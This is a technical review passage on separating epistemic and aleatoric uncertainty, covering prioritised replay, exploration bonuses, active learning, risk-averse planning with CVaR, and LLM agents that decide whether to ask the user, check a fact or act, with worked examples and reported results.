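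The method replaces the error with the score ½ ln(1 + E/A), where E is the epistemic uncertainty and A is the aleatoric uncertainty. E is the disagreement within an ensemble plus the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the observed target. The method includes the distance because all the networks may agree and still be wrong.

They also report that the epistemic part alone worked poorly as a priority. One likely reason is that the squared distance includes noise. If the agent has learned an average perfectly but the outcomes have a noise variance of 4, the expected squared distance is still 4. Dividing it by the aleatoric estimate gives 1 whatever the noise variance is, so noisy experiences no longer get extra priority.

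The first test had five options with the same average reward of 2 and standard deviations from about 0.1 to 2. Replay based on temporal-difference error concentrated on the noisiest option and neglected the most stable one. The new score gave more accurate estimates, about as accurate as those from an ideal priority that used the true distance from the average. In the second test, the agent crossed a grid with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end. The new score again beat temporal-difference error, but so did a count of how often the agent had visited each place, which requires no aleatoric estimate.

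The largest test used 57 Atari video games and an ensemble of ten prediction heads on a shared network. One baseline differed only in prioritising by temporal-difference error, so comparing the two is a fair test of the priority score. The new score had a higher median result across the games, although it did worse on a few, such as *Breakout*. Each result averages only three training runs. The main comparison also leaves out a priority based on the same ensemble's total variance, so it is stronger evidence for correcting for noise than for using a separate epistemic estimate. The ensemble made each training step about 60% slower on a CPU but only 12% slower on a GPU.

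Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use epistemic uncertainty to decide where the agent goes. Many exploration methods add an uncertainty bonus E to the estimated reward r. Ma and Lee object that r is itself unreliable when the agent knows little, so they replace it gradually:

guided reward = (1 − P) × r + P × E, where P = E / E_max

Here E_max is the largest epistemic uncertainty the agent can have. Suppose E_max is 1 and the agent has barely tried two actions, so E is 0.9 for both. Their estimated rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. Adding E to each reward as a bonus gives 1.1 and 1.7, so the agent strongly prefers the second action on very little evidence. The guided rewards are nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.89. Once E falls to 0.1 for both, the guided rewards are 0.19 and 0.73, and the agent follows its estimates.

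They prove that total regret over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and γ is the weight the agent gives the next step's reward relative to the current step's. For large T, this matches the best achievable rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The table gives average rewards over 500 runs of 1,000 steps on two small standard tasks.

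| Method | Chain (random outcomes) | Loop (no randomness) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided reward | 3,473 | 395 |
| Added bonus based on epistemic variance | 3,465 | not reported |
| Added bonus based on visit counts | 3,430 | 386 |
| Highest possible reward assumed for anything unknown | 3,090 | 394 |
| One plausible model drawn at random | 3,158 | 377 |
| No exploration bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

The agent without a bonus is the most useful baseline because it learns a similar model and differs mainly in ignoring its own uncertainty. The large gap on Loop suggests that an agent needs some measure of its ignorance. The exact formula matters less on these tasks, since the difference between the guided reward and the variance bonus on Chain is smaller than the statistical error. The guided reward had a clearer advantage on harder tasks, including a grid where reaching the only large reward takes a long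 series of correct moves.

Ma and Lee did not test a bonus based on total uncertainty, so we can't tell from their experiments how much separating out the noise helps. They prove that the method can fail if the agent starts out confidently wrong. In their example, an agent choosing between two options starts with low epistemic uncertainty and a mistaken belief about which is better, so it is likely to keep choosing the worse one indefinitely.

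### Which examples to label

In active learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples, selects others to be labelled, retrains and repeats. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether regret is a good basis for choosing which examples to label. They again used repeated human labels to calculate the model's true regret on each candidate. If epistemic uncertainty means regret, a perfect estimate of it would equal this value.

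On most of the DCIC datasets, the model started with 500 labelled images and selected another 500 for labelling in each of eight rounds. The table shows its test accuracy in percent, averaged over the rounds, when trained on one label per image. The last column gives the result for the best of nine ordinary scores computed from the same type of network.

| Dataset | Random choice | True regret | True noise | True risk | Best ordinary score |
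|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 77.1 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Pig | 51.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| Plankton | 87.2 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Turkey | 81.7 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 84.3 |

Choosing labels by true regret did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven DCIC datasets in this test. When the model learned from the full spread of human labels instead, choosing by true regret performed within 3% of choosing at random on every dataset. Across both kinds of training, an ordinary score beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. The ordinary scores included the entropy of the prediction, one minus the top-class probability, the margin between the top two classes, and several epistemic and total estimates.

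The results still give some support for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. With one label per image, choosing by true regret, a perfect epistemic score, led to higher accuracy on all seven datasets than choosing by true risk, a perfect total score. This is a fair comparison. Choosing by true noise led to lower accuracy than random choice on all seven, as the noisy-TV problem would predict. But choosing by true regret also did worse than random choice, so it is of little use to a laboratory.

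Results differed on the APPA-REAL photographs, where the model estimates a person's apparent age. With the full spread of labels, choosing by true regret produced smaller errors than choosing at random for all fourteen methods. For an ordinary ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with true regret, 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic estimate and 6.14 with its total estimate. The ensemble's own estimates were therefore about as useful as true regret.

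In practice, developers have to rely on estimates, and estimated epistemic uncertainty has no consistent advantage over estimated total uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 for thirteen methods under logarithmic loss. The comparison is fair because both estimates came from the same kind of model. Total uncertainty was the better guide to which labels to collect for seven methods and epistemic uncertainty for four, with two ties. Most differences were small, but the two largest, 4.9 and 2.4 percentage points, favoured total uncertainty.

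### Why the largest error is not the best label

Regret measures how wrong the current model is about one input, but the value of a label depends on how much it improves the retrained model across all inputs. An image can have high regret because it is unlike any other, and its label then helps with almost nothing else. An image near the boundary between two common classes may have modest regret, but its label can improve predictions for thousands of similar images. Entropy and the margin between the top two classes tend to pick out these boundary images, which may be why they did well.

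Some regret also comes from an unsuitable network or incomplete training, which a new label may not correct. On ambiguous images, a single label can make the model more overconfident, which could explain why true regret did worse when the model received only one label per image.

Selecting images in large batches can also waste labels. If a model is used to select 500 images at once, hundreds of them may expose the same mistake, although labeling a few would have been enough to correct it. Random selection avoids this because it spreads the labels over the whole dataset.

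Different aims call for different observations, even when everything about a problem is known. Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem with known noise and a known true curve, then marked the 20% of inputs that each ideal score ranked highest. For any two of the scores BALD, expected error reduction and regret, at most 35% of the inputs marked for either were marked for both.

Success at active learning is weak evidence that an epistemic estimate is accurate. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which examples to label for the same type of network. Methods that produced more accurate models also tended to produce models with lower average regret, with a correlation of 0.76 under logarithmic loss. The correlation between accuracy and how well the models' epistemic estimates identified their remaining errors was only 0.17.

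### When plain entropy is enough

Entropy is a sensible first choice for active learning when labels are mostly clean or equally noisy everywhere. It needs only one network and one run per candidate, and a separate epistemic estimate would change the ranking little in these cases.

Noise also does limited damage when a policy can request each label only once. If 500 images in a large collection are inherently ambiguous, a policy that selects images by entropy may waste half of a 1,000-label budget on them, but at most a tenth of a 5,000-label budget. A robot in front of a television has no such limit, because it can watch the screen indefinitely. Separate estimates are therefore most valuable when an agent can repeat its observations and some sources are much noisier than others.

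Before training an ensemble, a laboratory can check how much noise matters by asking several experts to label the same small random sample of images. If they nearly always agree, entropy is unlikely to waste many labels. If they disagree often about some kinds of image and rarely about others, the laboratory should compare entropy with BALD and with random choice, which even a perfect measure of regret sometimes failed to beat. None of these scores can make up for a collection that lacks the right cases, as in the drug trial that enrols only adults.

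## Acting cautiously when outcomes are risky

A cautious agent may have to avoid an action because it knows little about it, whereas an exploring agent would try the action for that reason. A robot that has never crossed a wet floor might fall, and a treatment with the best average result might badly harm a few patients. Cautious policies give up some expected reward to make such outcomes less likely. Researchers disagree about whether these policies should weigh aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately or guard against bad outcomes whatever their source.

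### Penalties and worst outcomes

The simplest cautious policy subtracts a penalty from each action's expected return:

score = expected return − β × standard deviation

Here β sets how cautious the policy is. For costs or travel times, where lower is better, the policy adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of risk because surprisingly good results raise it as much as bad ones do.

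Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad outcomes. It is the mean of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share α:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)]

Z is the return, and VaR_α(Z) is the level that Z falls at or below with probability α. CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes when α is 0.1, and the expected return when α is 1.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi service. At the start of each day it doesn't know how busy the roads are. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the taxis will find out by driving. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings add noise. Suppose a trip through the city centre has these possible durations:

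| Roads | Lights | Probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Good | 0.4 | 15 |
| Clear | Bad | 0.4 | 20 |
| Congested | Good | 0.1 | 30 |
| Congested | Bad | 0.1 | 55 |

The drive through the centre takes 22.5 minutes on average. If a ring road always takes 25, a service that minimises expected time will choose the centre. But the worst 10% of trips through the centre take 55 minutes, so a service that minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 will choose the ring road. So will one that adds a penalty of β times the standard deviation, which is 11.7 minutes for the centre, if β is above about 0.21.

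Considering only one kind of uncertainty can understate the risk. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a version of CVaR that averages out the noise under each candidate process and then takes the worst candidates. For the taxi, this gives 42.5 minutes, the average time on congested roads. A passenger with 50 minutes to catch a train would seem safe but would miss it one time in ten. A planner that allows for bad lights but assumes clear roads would underestimate the time even more, with a worst case of 20 minutes.

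### Weighting the two kinds separately

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) let the user decide how much each kind of uncertainty counts. They train a neural network on recorded data to model a machine's behaviour. The network has a distribution over its weights and an extra random input. Uncertainty about the weights is epistemic, and the random input represents noise.

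To evaluate a policy, they draw several settings of the weights and simulate several runs with each. Suppose the costs at one step are 4 and 6 under one setting and 9 and 11 under another. The average costs are 5 and 10, so the epistemic variance is 6.25. The variance within each setting is 1, which is the aleatoric part. They then look for the policy that minimises

expected total cost + Σ_t √(β²E_t + γ²A_t)

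where E_t and A_t are the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the cost at step t. In the example, the penalty is 2.69 if both weights are 1, 2.5 if only the epistemic part counts and 1 if only the aleatoric part counts. Setting β equal to γ gives an ordinary penalty on total uncertainty, which is a fair single-score baseline.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the method on a wind turbine simulator and on one that resembles an industrial plant. The data came from a controller that rarely varied its behaviour, which left the model uncertain about much of what each machine could do. They judged policies by their actual cost and by model bias, the squared gap between the average costs the model predicted and those in the simulator.

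On the industrial simulator, the policy with no penalty had high costs and high model bias. Penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off, and adding an aleatoric penalty made the results worse. On the wind turbine, the best policies had a large aleatoric weight (γ = 7.5). Depeweg and colleagues attribute this to the strong effect of turbulence on costs in noisy conditions.

These results favour separate weights, but only moderately. With two weights to adjust instead of one, the best setting is likely to look better even by chance. The epistemic penalty is itself an estimate of model bias, so judging policies partly by model bias gives it an advantage. Because the best weights differed between the two machines, a developer would have to find them again for each new system.

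Unequal weights can also correct a flaw in the penalty. It adds up the standard deviations of individual steps, which treats noise as if it accumulated like a shared error. For the two plants described earlier, each with a daily variance of 10, this sum over 100 days is 316, but the true standard deviation of the 100-day total is 104 for the mostly aleatoric plant and 300 for the mostly epistemic one. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0.1, the reciprocal of the square root of the number of days, gives the correct total for both plants.

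However, weighting epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately requires an accurate split between them. Depeweg and colleagues found that their estimates matched those of a much slower reference method under one training setting but not under others. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the same kind of network, trained with a common method, can fit its data well and still divide the uncertainty inaccurately.

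### Avoiding noise while seeking the unknown

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, give the two kinds of uncertainty opposite signs. Their planner controls simulated robots with an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state and a variance. At every step, it samples many sequences of actions, simulates their results, and samples again near the best ones. After several rounds, it carries out the first action and starts over. The cost of a sequence is

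expected cost + w_A × aleatoric penalty − w_E × epistemic bonus + safety penalty

The aleatoric penalty is the sum of the predicted noise along the simulated path. The epistemic bonus is the sum of the disagreement between the networks. The planner measures this disagreement by giving all the networks the same averaged state at each step, so that simulated paths drifting apart because of noise aren't counted as disagreement.

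One of their tasks has three bridges over lava. The shortest is exposed to random gusts, the longest has walls, and the third has no wind but is dangerous for an unskilled agent because it has no walls. The next table uses invented numbers for the windy and walled bridges, with all the weights set to 1.

| | Windy bridge | Walled bridge, unfamiliar | Walled bridge, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
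| Expected cost | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Aleatoric standard deviation | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost with a penalty on total uncertainty | 16.1 | 17.1 | 14 |
| Cost with an aleatoric penalty and an epistemic bonus | 15 | 10 | 14 |

A planner that penalises total uncertainty chooses a windy bridge over a walled one and never learns that the walled one is better. A planner that penalises aleatoric uncertainty but gives a bonus for epistemic uncertainty tries the walled bridge and keeps using it after the bonus has gone.

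Vlastelica and colleagues conclude that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is essential for good performance in uncertain, safety-critical tasks. They added noise to other tasks, including a running robot whose movements become erratic above a certain speed and a robot arm that may drop a box in part of its workspace. Their baseline minimised expected cost and ignored risk. Beating it shows that accounting for uncertainty in some way helps the planner, but the fair single-score baseline would have penalised the ensemble's total uncertainty.

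The planner's safety penalty applies whenever the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit, whether the risk comes from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The planner therefore explores unfamiliar states only where its model predicts that this is safe enough.

### One measure for all bad outcomes

The argument for a single measure is that a crash is equally bad whether a gust of wind or a faulty model caused it. Rigter and colleagues (2021) apply CVaR to the total return of an agent that starts with a belief about its environment and updates that belief as it acts. They prove that this guards against both kinds of uncertainty.

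Their proof describes CVaR as the expected return against an adversary that can multiply the probability of any candidate process, and of any event within it, as long as the product of the multipliers along any sequence of events is at most 1/α. For the taxi, α = 0.1, so the product can be at most 10. The adversary can make congestion certain with a multiplier of 5, since its probability was 0.2, and bad lights certain with a multiplier of 2. The product is then 10, and the result is the 55-minute trip. The adversary divides its allowance between ignorance and noise in whatever way does the most harm, so the designer doesn't have to set a weight for each.

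This method can also account for the value of learning, because the plan includes how the agent's belief will change. For example, a taxi could check traffic on the first street before committing to a route. The plan is hard to compute because the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with its length. Rigter and colleagues use a tree search to focus on the most promising situations, and their algorithm clearly outperformed the baselines on two test problems.

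In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) similarly limit the average value at risk (another name for CVaR) over a robot's whole planned path. They approximate this limit with random samples, and their simulations include uncertain terrain and obstacles.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent may choose unfamiliar actions because its model wrongly predicts high rewards for them. The paper's algorithm, 1R2R, discourages this with the same risk measure it uses against noise. For each simulated action, it draws several possible next states from an ensemble, shifts the probabilities towards those with the lowest value, and picks one. It then trains the policy on these pessimistic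 simulations together with the real data.

If the predictions are bell-shaped and value changes in proportion to the next state, CVaR is

expected value − k√(A + E)

where A and E are the aleatoric and epistemic variances of the value, and k is about 1.755 for α = 0.1. An action with variances of 9 and 1 therefore gets the same penalty, 5.55, as one with variances of 1 and 9. In a one-step example, ordinary training chose an action outside the range of the data. CVaR chose a familiar action, and it also passed over the familiar action with the highest average reward because the result was too noisy.

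### Comparisons with methods that handle one kind

Rigter and colleagues compared 1R2R with other offline methods and with versions of 1R2R that lacked the ensemble or the risk measure. One task was to exchange currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuated. Another was to choose doses of two HIV drugs whose effects varied at random. The table gives scores for the worst 10% of runs and for the average run. Higher scores are better.

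| Method | Guards against | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | Both, with one measure | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model | Noise only | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | Model error only | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | Neither | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | Both, with separate techniques | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

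On the currency task, noise was the main danger. Guarding against noise alone worked almost as well as guarding against both kinds of uncertainty, while RAMBO earned more on average but did badly in the worst runs. On the HIV task, RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R. The single-model version scored lower, but its results varied so much between training runs that the gap could be chance. 1R2R's main strength is that it did well on both tasks without requiring anyone to know in advance which kind of uncertainty would matter.

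CODAC is the closest alternative to 1R2R that treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions and uses a risk measure for noise. It did slightly better than 1R2R on the currency task and much worse on the HIV task. CODAC also differs from 1R2R in learning without a model of the environment, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether separate treatment caused these results.

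Rigter and colleagues also used twelve datasets from simulated hopping and walking robots subject to random forces. In the worst 10% of runs, 1R2R with CVaR scored higher than CODAC on nine datasets and higher than RAMBO on eight. It did poorly on some datasets that included expert behaviour, scoring 10.8 on one of them, compared with 60.2 for a simple method that ignores risk and stays close to the recorded actions.

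The experiments show that a single measure can work well, but they don't test whether separate weights would work better, because no version of 1R2R weighted the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Rigter and colleagues suggest that separate weights might help if the estimates are poorly calibrated. For example, a weight of 2 on epistemic standard deviation would correct an ensemble that reports half the true value. Poor calibration is a real possibility, because Young's results for linear models show that the size of an ensemble's disagreement can depend on arbitrary training choices.

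The penalty also depends on whether the policy applies the measure to the total or to each step. For the two plants, the CVaR penalty on the 100-day total at α = 0.1 is 183 if the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric and 527 if it is mostly epistemic. A single measure applied to an accurate distribution of the total can therefore distinguish the two cases. 1R2R applies its measure at each step and draws afresh from the ensemble every time, so it would give both plants a penalty of 555. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that applying the measure at each step can make a policy too cautious.

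### When to fear the unknown and when to explore it

The two approaches mostly address different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. In offline learning, an agent can't practise on the unfamiliar walled bridge before its performance counts. The walled bridge's total of 17.1 is then a reasonable basis for avoiding it, and the windy bridge, at 16.1, is the better choice. In this setting, both kinds of uncertainty count against an action, so one measure can cover them.

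An agent that learns as it acts can benefit from trying the walled bridge early. Aleatoric uncertainty still counts against an action, but epistemic uncertainty may count in its favour, and a penalty based only on total uncertainty can't reflect both effects. A planner that calculates how its beliefs will change, as in the Bayes-adaptive method, doesn't need an explicit bonus for epistemic uncertainty. Such planning usually takes too much computation, and a bonus can be used instead because it takes less.

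Even when an agent has many decisions left to make, exploring to reduce epistemic uncertainty is worthwhile only if the agent can survive its mistakes. A delivery robot may try an unfamiliar corridor on its first day, but it should not try a staircase if a fall could destroy it.

How often a policy will run also matters. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) explains that robust methods, which prepare for the worst plausible model but average over noise, suit policies that run many times. A taxi company with thousands of trips can tolerate random delays better than a mistaken belief about the roads, while a passenger with a train to catch cares about both. The company therefore has reason to give epistemic uncertainty more weight, even offline, unless it applies a single measure to the joint distribution of all its trips.

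### Recent systems and what their ablations show

Three recent studies include ablations, which test a system by removing one part at a time, but none of these ablations compares separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates with a single score from the same model.

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a policy that tries to improve on recorded behaviour with one that imitates it. Ten networks estimate the value of each policy's proposed action. The system uses the ambitious action if

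median value − f × disagreement ≥ median value of the imitated action

Suppose the ambitious action has a median value of 100 and a disagreement of 4, and the imitated action has a median value of 95. If f is 1, the ambitious action's value after the penalty is 96, so the system chooses it. If f is 2, that value falls to 92, and the system chooses the imitated action. On expert recordings of a simulated running robot, the ambitious policy alone scored 75.5, imitation alone 92.6 and the combination 94.7. On similar recordings of a hopping robot, the combination scored only 37.8, compared with 110.6 for imitation. The networks' estimates for unfamiliar actions differed too little, so the system chose the ambitious policy's action too often.

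The factor f depends on the spread of total rewards across the recordings, which Neggatu and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty. They take a wider spread as a sign of varied data, so it makes the system less cautious, whereas a system that avoided noise would become more cautious. Replacing f with a constant lowered the average score on five of six datasets, although the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. Because the spread is a single number for a whole dataset, this ablation shows the benefit of adjusting caution to the dataset, but not that separate estimates improve individual decisions.

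In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. During training, the car follows a rule-based expert's advice for five steps when either its epistemic or its aleatoric estimate is high compared with recent values. The expert is then unavailable for the next five steps. This raised the success rate from 67.0% to 73.5% in fairly dense traffic, and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest traffic.

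The baseline had no expert, so much of the gain may come from the advice itself. The gain also depended heavily on how long the car followed the expert. When the advice lasted only one step, the success rates were 67.3% and 52.7%, no better overall than the baseline. The ablations varied the length of the advice, the total amount available and the formula for epistemic uncertainty, but none removed either trigger or replaced both with total uncertainty.

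Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a simpler safety rule, added after training, that brakes the car to a stop when its aleatoric uncertainty is unusually high. In fairly dense traffic, this raised the best version's success rate to 76%. The improvement is small compared with the variation between runs, and the rule uses only one estimate.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that agents should explore what they don't know and be pessimistic only about noise. Agents often overestimate the value of their actions because they tend to pick those with errors in their favour. To counter this, the method lowers each value estimate by β times the spread of the outcome one step ahead. Özalp classifies this spread as aleatoric, although it includes variation caused by the agent's changing policy, which can occur even in an environment without noise.

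This version beat one that took the lower of two value estimates, a form of epistemic pessimism, on eight of nine simulated control tasks. The comparison is not quite even, because Özalp chose β and a setting that prevents overfitting separately for each task. β had large effects. On a hopping robot, raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 1,132 to 3,364. On a lunar lander in strong wind and turbulence, the same change lowered the score from 266 to −78, and that task went best with no penalty for noise. Özalp didn't test a penalty on total uncertainty.

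### When conditions change after training

A cautious policy should ideally cope with physical conditions it was not trained on, such as a heavier load, a worn motor or an icy road. The driving experiment comes closest to testing this because its test junctions did not appear in training, but they differed from the training junctions mainly in layout. In the 1R2R experiments on robots subject to random forces, the training recordings already included those forces. These tests therefore measure caution about noise and gaps in the data more than robustness to new physics.

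Neither approach automatically protects against such changes. If every model in an ensemble has learned from braking on dry roads, they may all predict a stopping distance of 20 metres on ice when the true distance is 60. Separate penalties and CVaR will then both treat braking late as safe. A developer can add models of icy roads to the ensemble, and CVaR will account for them if they are plausible enough to affect the worst outcomes. With α = 0.1, a 1% chance of ice raises the average of the worst 10% of stopping distances from 20 metres to only 24.

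## Deciding whether an AI agent should ask, look up or act

An agent built on a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a customer database or a booking system and exchanging messages with the user. When it is unsure of its next step, it can often settle the doubt by asking the user or looking something up, or it can go ahead anyway. A low confidence score is a reason not to go ahead, but it doesn't show whether the user or a tool has the missing information.

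Suppose an airline's agent gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5. In one case the request is unclear, because the customer wants "a later flight", which could mean this evening or tomorrow morning. In the other, the customer has asked for this evening's flight, but the agent doesn't know whether the airline's rules let it change the ticket or require it to cancel the ticket and buy a new one. A wrong action has a loss of 1, a question to the customer has a loss of 0.1 and a look-up has a loss of 0.02. The customer knows which flight they want but doesn't know the airline's rules.

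| Option | Expected loss, unclear request | Expected loss, unclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask the customer | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Look it up | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The agent's confidence is 0.5 in both cases, but it should ask in one and look up information in the other. This is the earlier deferral rule with two helpers instead of one, so the agent should choose the helper with the larger net gain.

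A single score can still work well if the agent looks things up whenever its confidence is low, then asks the customer if its confidence is still low. The expected loss is then 0.12 for the unclear request and 0.02 for the unclear rule. Separate estimates would reduce the first loss by only 0.02, because the agent could ask straight away, and would not change the second. If each look-up added 0.30 to the loss instead of 0.02, the loss for the unclear request would be 0.40, compared with 0.10 for asking straight away. Separating the sources of doubt is therefore most useful when an unnecessary look-up or question adds a large loss.

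### Getting two estimates from one model

A deployed language model is a single set of weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the standard formula therefore gives exactly zero epistemic uncertainty, because there are no other candidate models whose predictions could differ. If a model splits its probability between "head" and "tail" in the earlier Swahili example, the formula would count all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although a dictionary would remove it.

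Developers can construct the missing second-order distribution, for example by training several small add-on modules for the same model. This requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't share.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model. A language model first writes several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might be that the country is the United States. A language model then answers each clarified version ten times, and the method groups answers that mean the same thing. If Y is the answer and C is the clarification, the total entropy splits as before:

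H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

The first term on the right measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, so it is high when the question is ambiguous. The second is the average entropy that remains once the question is clear, and it is high when the model lacks the information needed to answer.

The formula is the same as for an ensemble, but the labels are reversed. Disagreement between the answers to different clarifications is the aleatoric part, because learning more about presidents would not show which country the user meant. Hou and colleagues use the remaining entropy to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

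The disagreement term scored 0.717 at identifying ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people had searched for on Google. Guessing scores 0.5, and three single-score baselines, including semantic entropy and the model's own stated confidence, scored about 0.55. On instructions written to be obviously ambiguous, the disagreement term scored 0.813 and semantic entropy 0.660.

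The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the split. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for AmbigQA after seeing 16 similar questions as examples, while the baselines used the weaker GPT-3.5 and had no such help finding ambiguities. The test also left out the fair baseline, which is the total entropy from the same clarified answers. The score depended heavily on the quality of the clarifications, rising to 0.898 when they came from the dataset's human annotations.

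### Sending each doubt to its source

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, apply this idea to an agent's actions. Their system, PROUR, chooses before each step whether to ask the user, check a fact or act:

1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes five interpretations of what the user wants, each without seeing the others.
2. For each interpretation, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a particular search or booking. PROUR combines these into one list and removes invalid actions and duplicates.
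3. The model calculates how probable each action on the list is under each interpretation.
4. PROUR computes the disagreement between the interpretations and the average entropy within them.
5. If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. Otherwise, if the remaining entropy is above 0.20, it checks a fact. If both are low, the agent acts.

The table applies this rule to the airline example, with two interpretations and two possible actions for simplicity.

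| | Unclear request | Unclear rule | Nothing unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first action, interpretation 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the first action, interpretation 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Disagreement between interpretations | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Decision | Ask the user | Check a fact | Act |

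Like Hou and colleagues, Li and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic. In the earlier example of a two-model ensemble, the same disagreement of 0.368 counted as epistemic. A rule such as "look it up when epistemic uncertainty is high" therefore depends on disagreement in the ensemble but on the remaining entropy in Li and colleagues' system. If a developer copied the rule from one to the other, the agent would ask users questions it should look up in the database.

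PROUR asks the user questions before it checks facts, because the facts worth checking can depend on what the user wants. A small language model writes both the questions for the user and the factual questions. The user's replies go back to the agent. A separate model answers the factual questions, using tools that can read but not change the company's records. That model must cite a record, a calculation or a company policy, or report that it has too little evidence.

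The question-writing model learned by trial and error. It was rewarded for how much seeing the reply increased the average log-probability per token that it gave to the right target. The target was the user's true goal for questions to the user, and the correct next action for questions of fact. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 during training, which means that a typical reply roughly doubled the probability of each token in the target. The reward extends one from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), in which the agent asks only the user, and only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal.

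### Results on customer-service tasks

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards. The table gives the percentage of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks it completed, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
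| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.40 | 28.9 |
| PROUR, checking facts only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.85 | 30.7 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.15 | 23.2 |
| Prompted router | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.75 | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.17 | 21.3 |

The prompted router is the most informative baseline. It uses the same agent and trained question writer as PROUR, but a language model chooses between asking, checking and acting without computing either uncertainty estimate. PROUR outperforms it by 2.4 percentage points on average. That amounts to about four retail tasks and less than one airline task, so the difference could be due to chance.

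PROUR was much better than the prompted router at identifying the right source. On 240 labelled airline decisions, its average F1 score across the three options was 74.0%, compared with 54.2% for the prompted router. Part of this gap may come from calibration, since Li and colleagues used 240 labelled retail decisions to choose PROUR's thresholds but did not calibrate the prompted router. The gain of about 20 points in choosing the source led to only 2.4 points more in completed tasks.

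The wording of the questions mattered more than the choice of whom to ask. When an untrained version of the same small model wrote the questions, PROUR's success rate fell to 22.51%, below that of the prompted router with the trained question writer.

None of the baselines used PROUR's total entropy. A fair single-score policy would make the same model calls, add the disagreement to the remaining entropy, and check facts whenever the total was high. It would ask the user only if the total stayed high afterwards. The versions that only ask or only check can't substitute for this policy, because each lacks one of the two actions. The experiment therefore supports letting an agent both ask and check more clearly than it supports separating the two estimates.

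A fixed order might work well, because most of the missing information was in the company's own systems. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 uncertain steps from earlier τ-bench runs and found that 89.1% concerned facts such as an order's status and 10.9% the user's wishes. In 645 cases, the agent had asked the user for something it could have looked up. But the version that only checked facts completed fewer retail tasks than the agent alone, so the rarer questions about the user's wishes can matter disproportionately.

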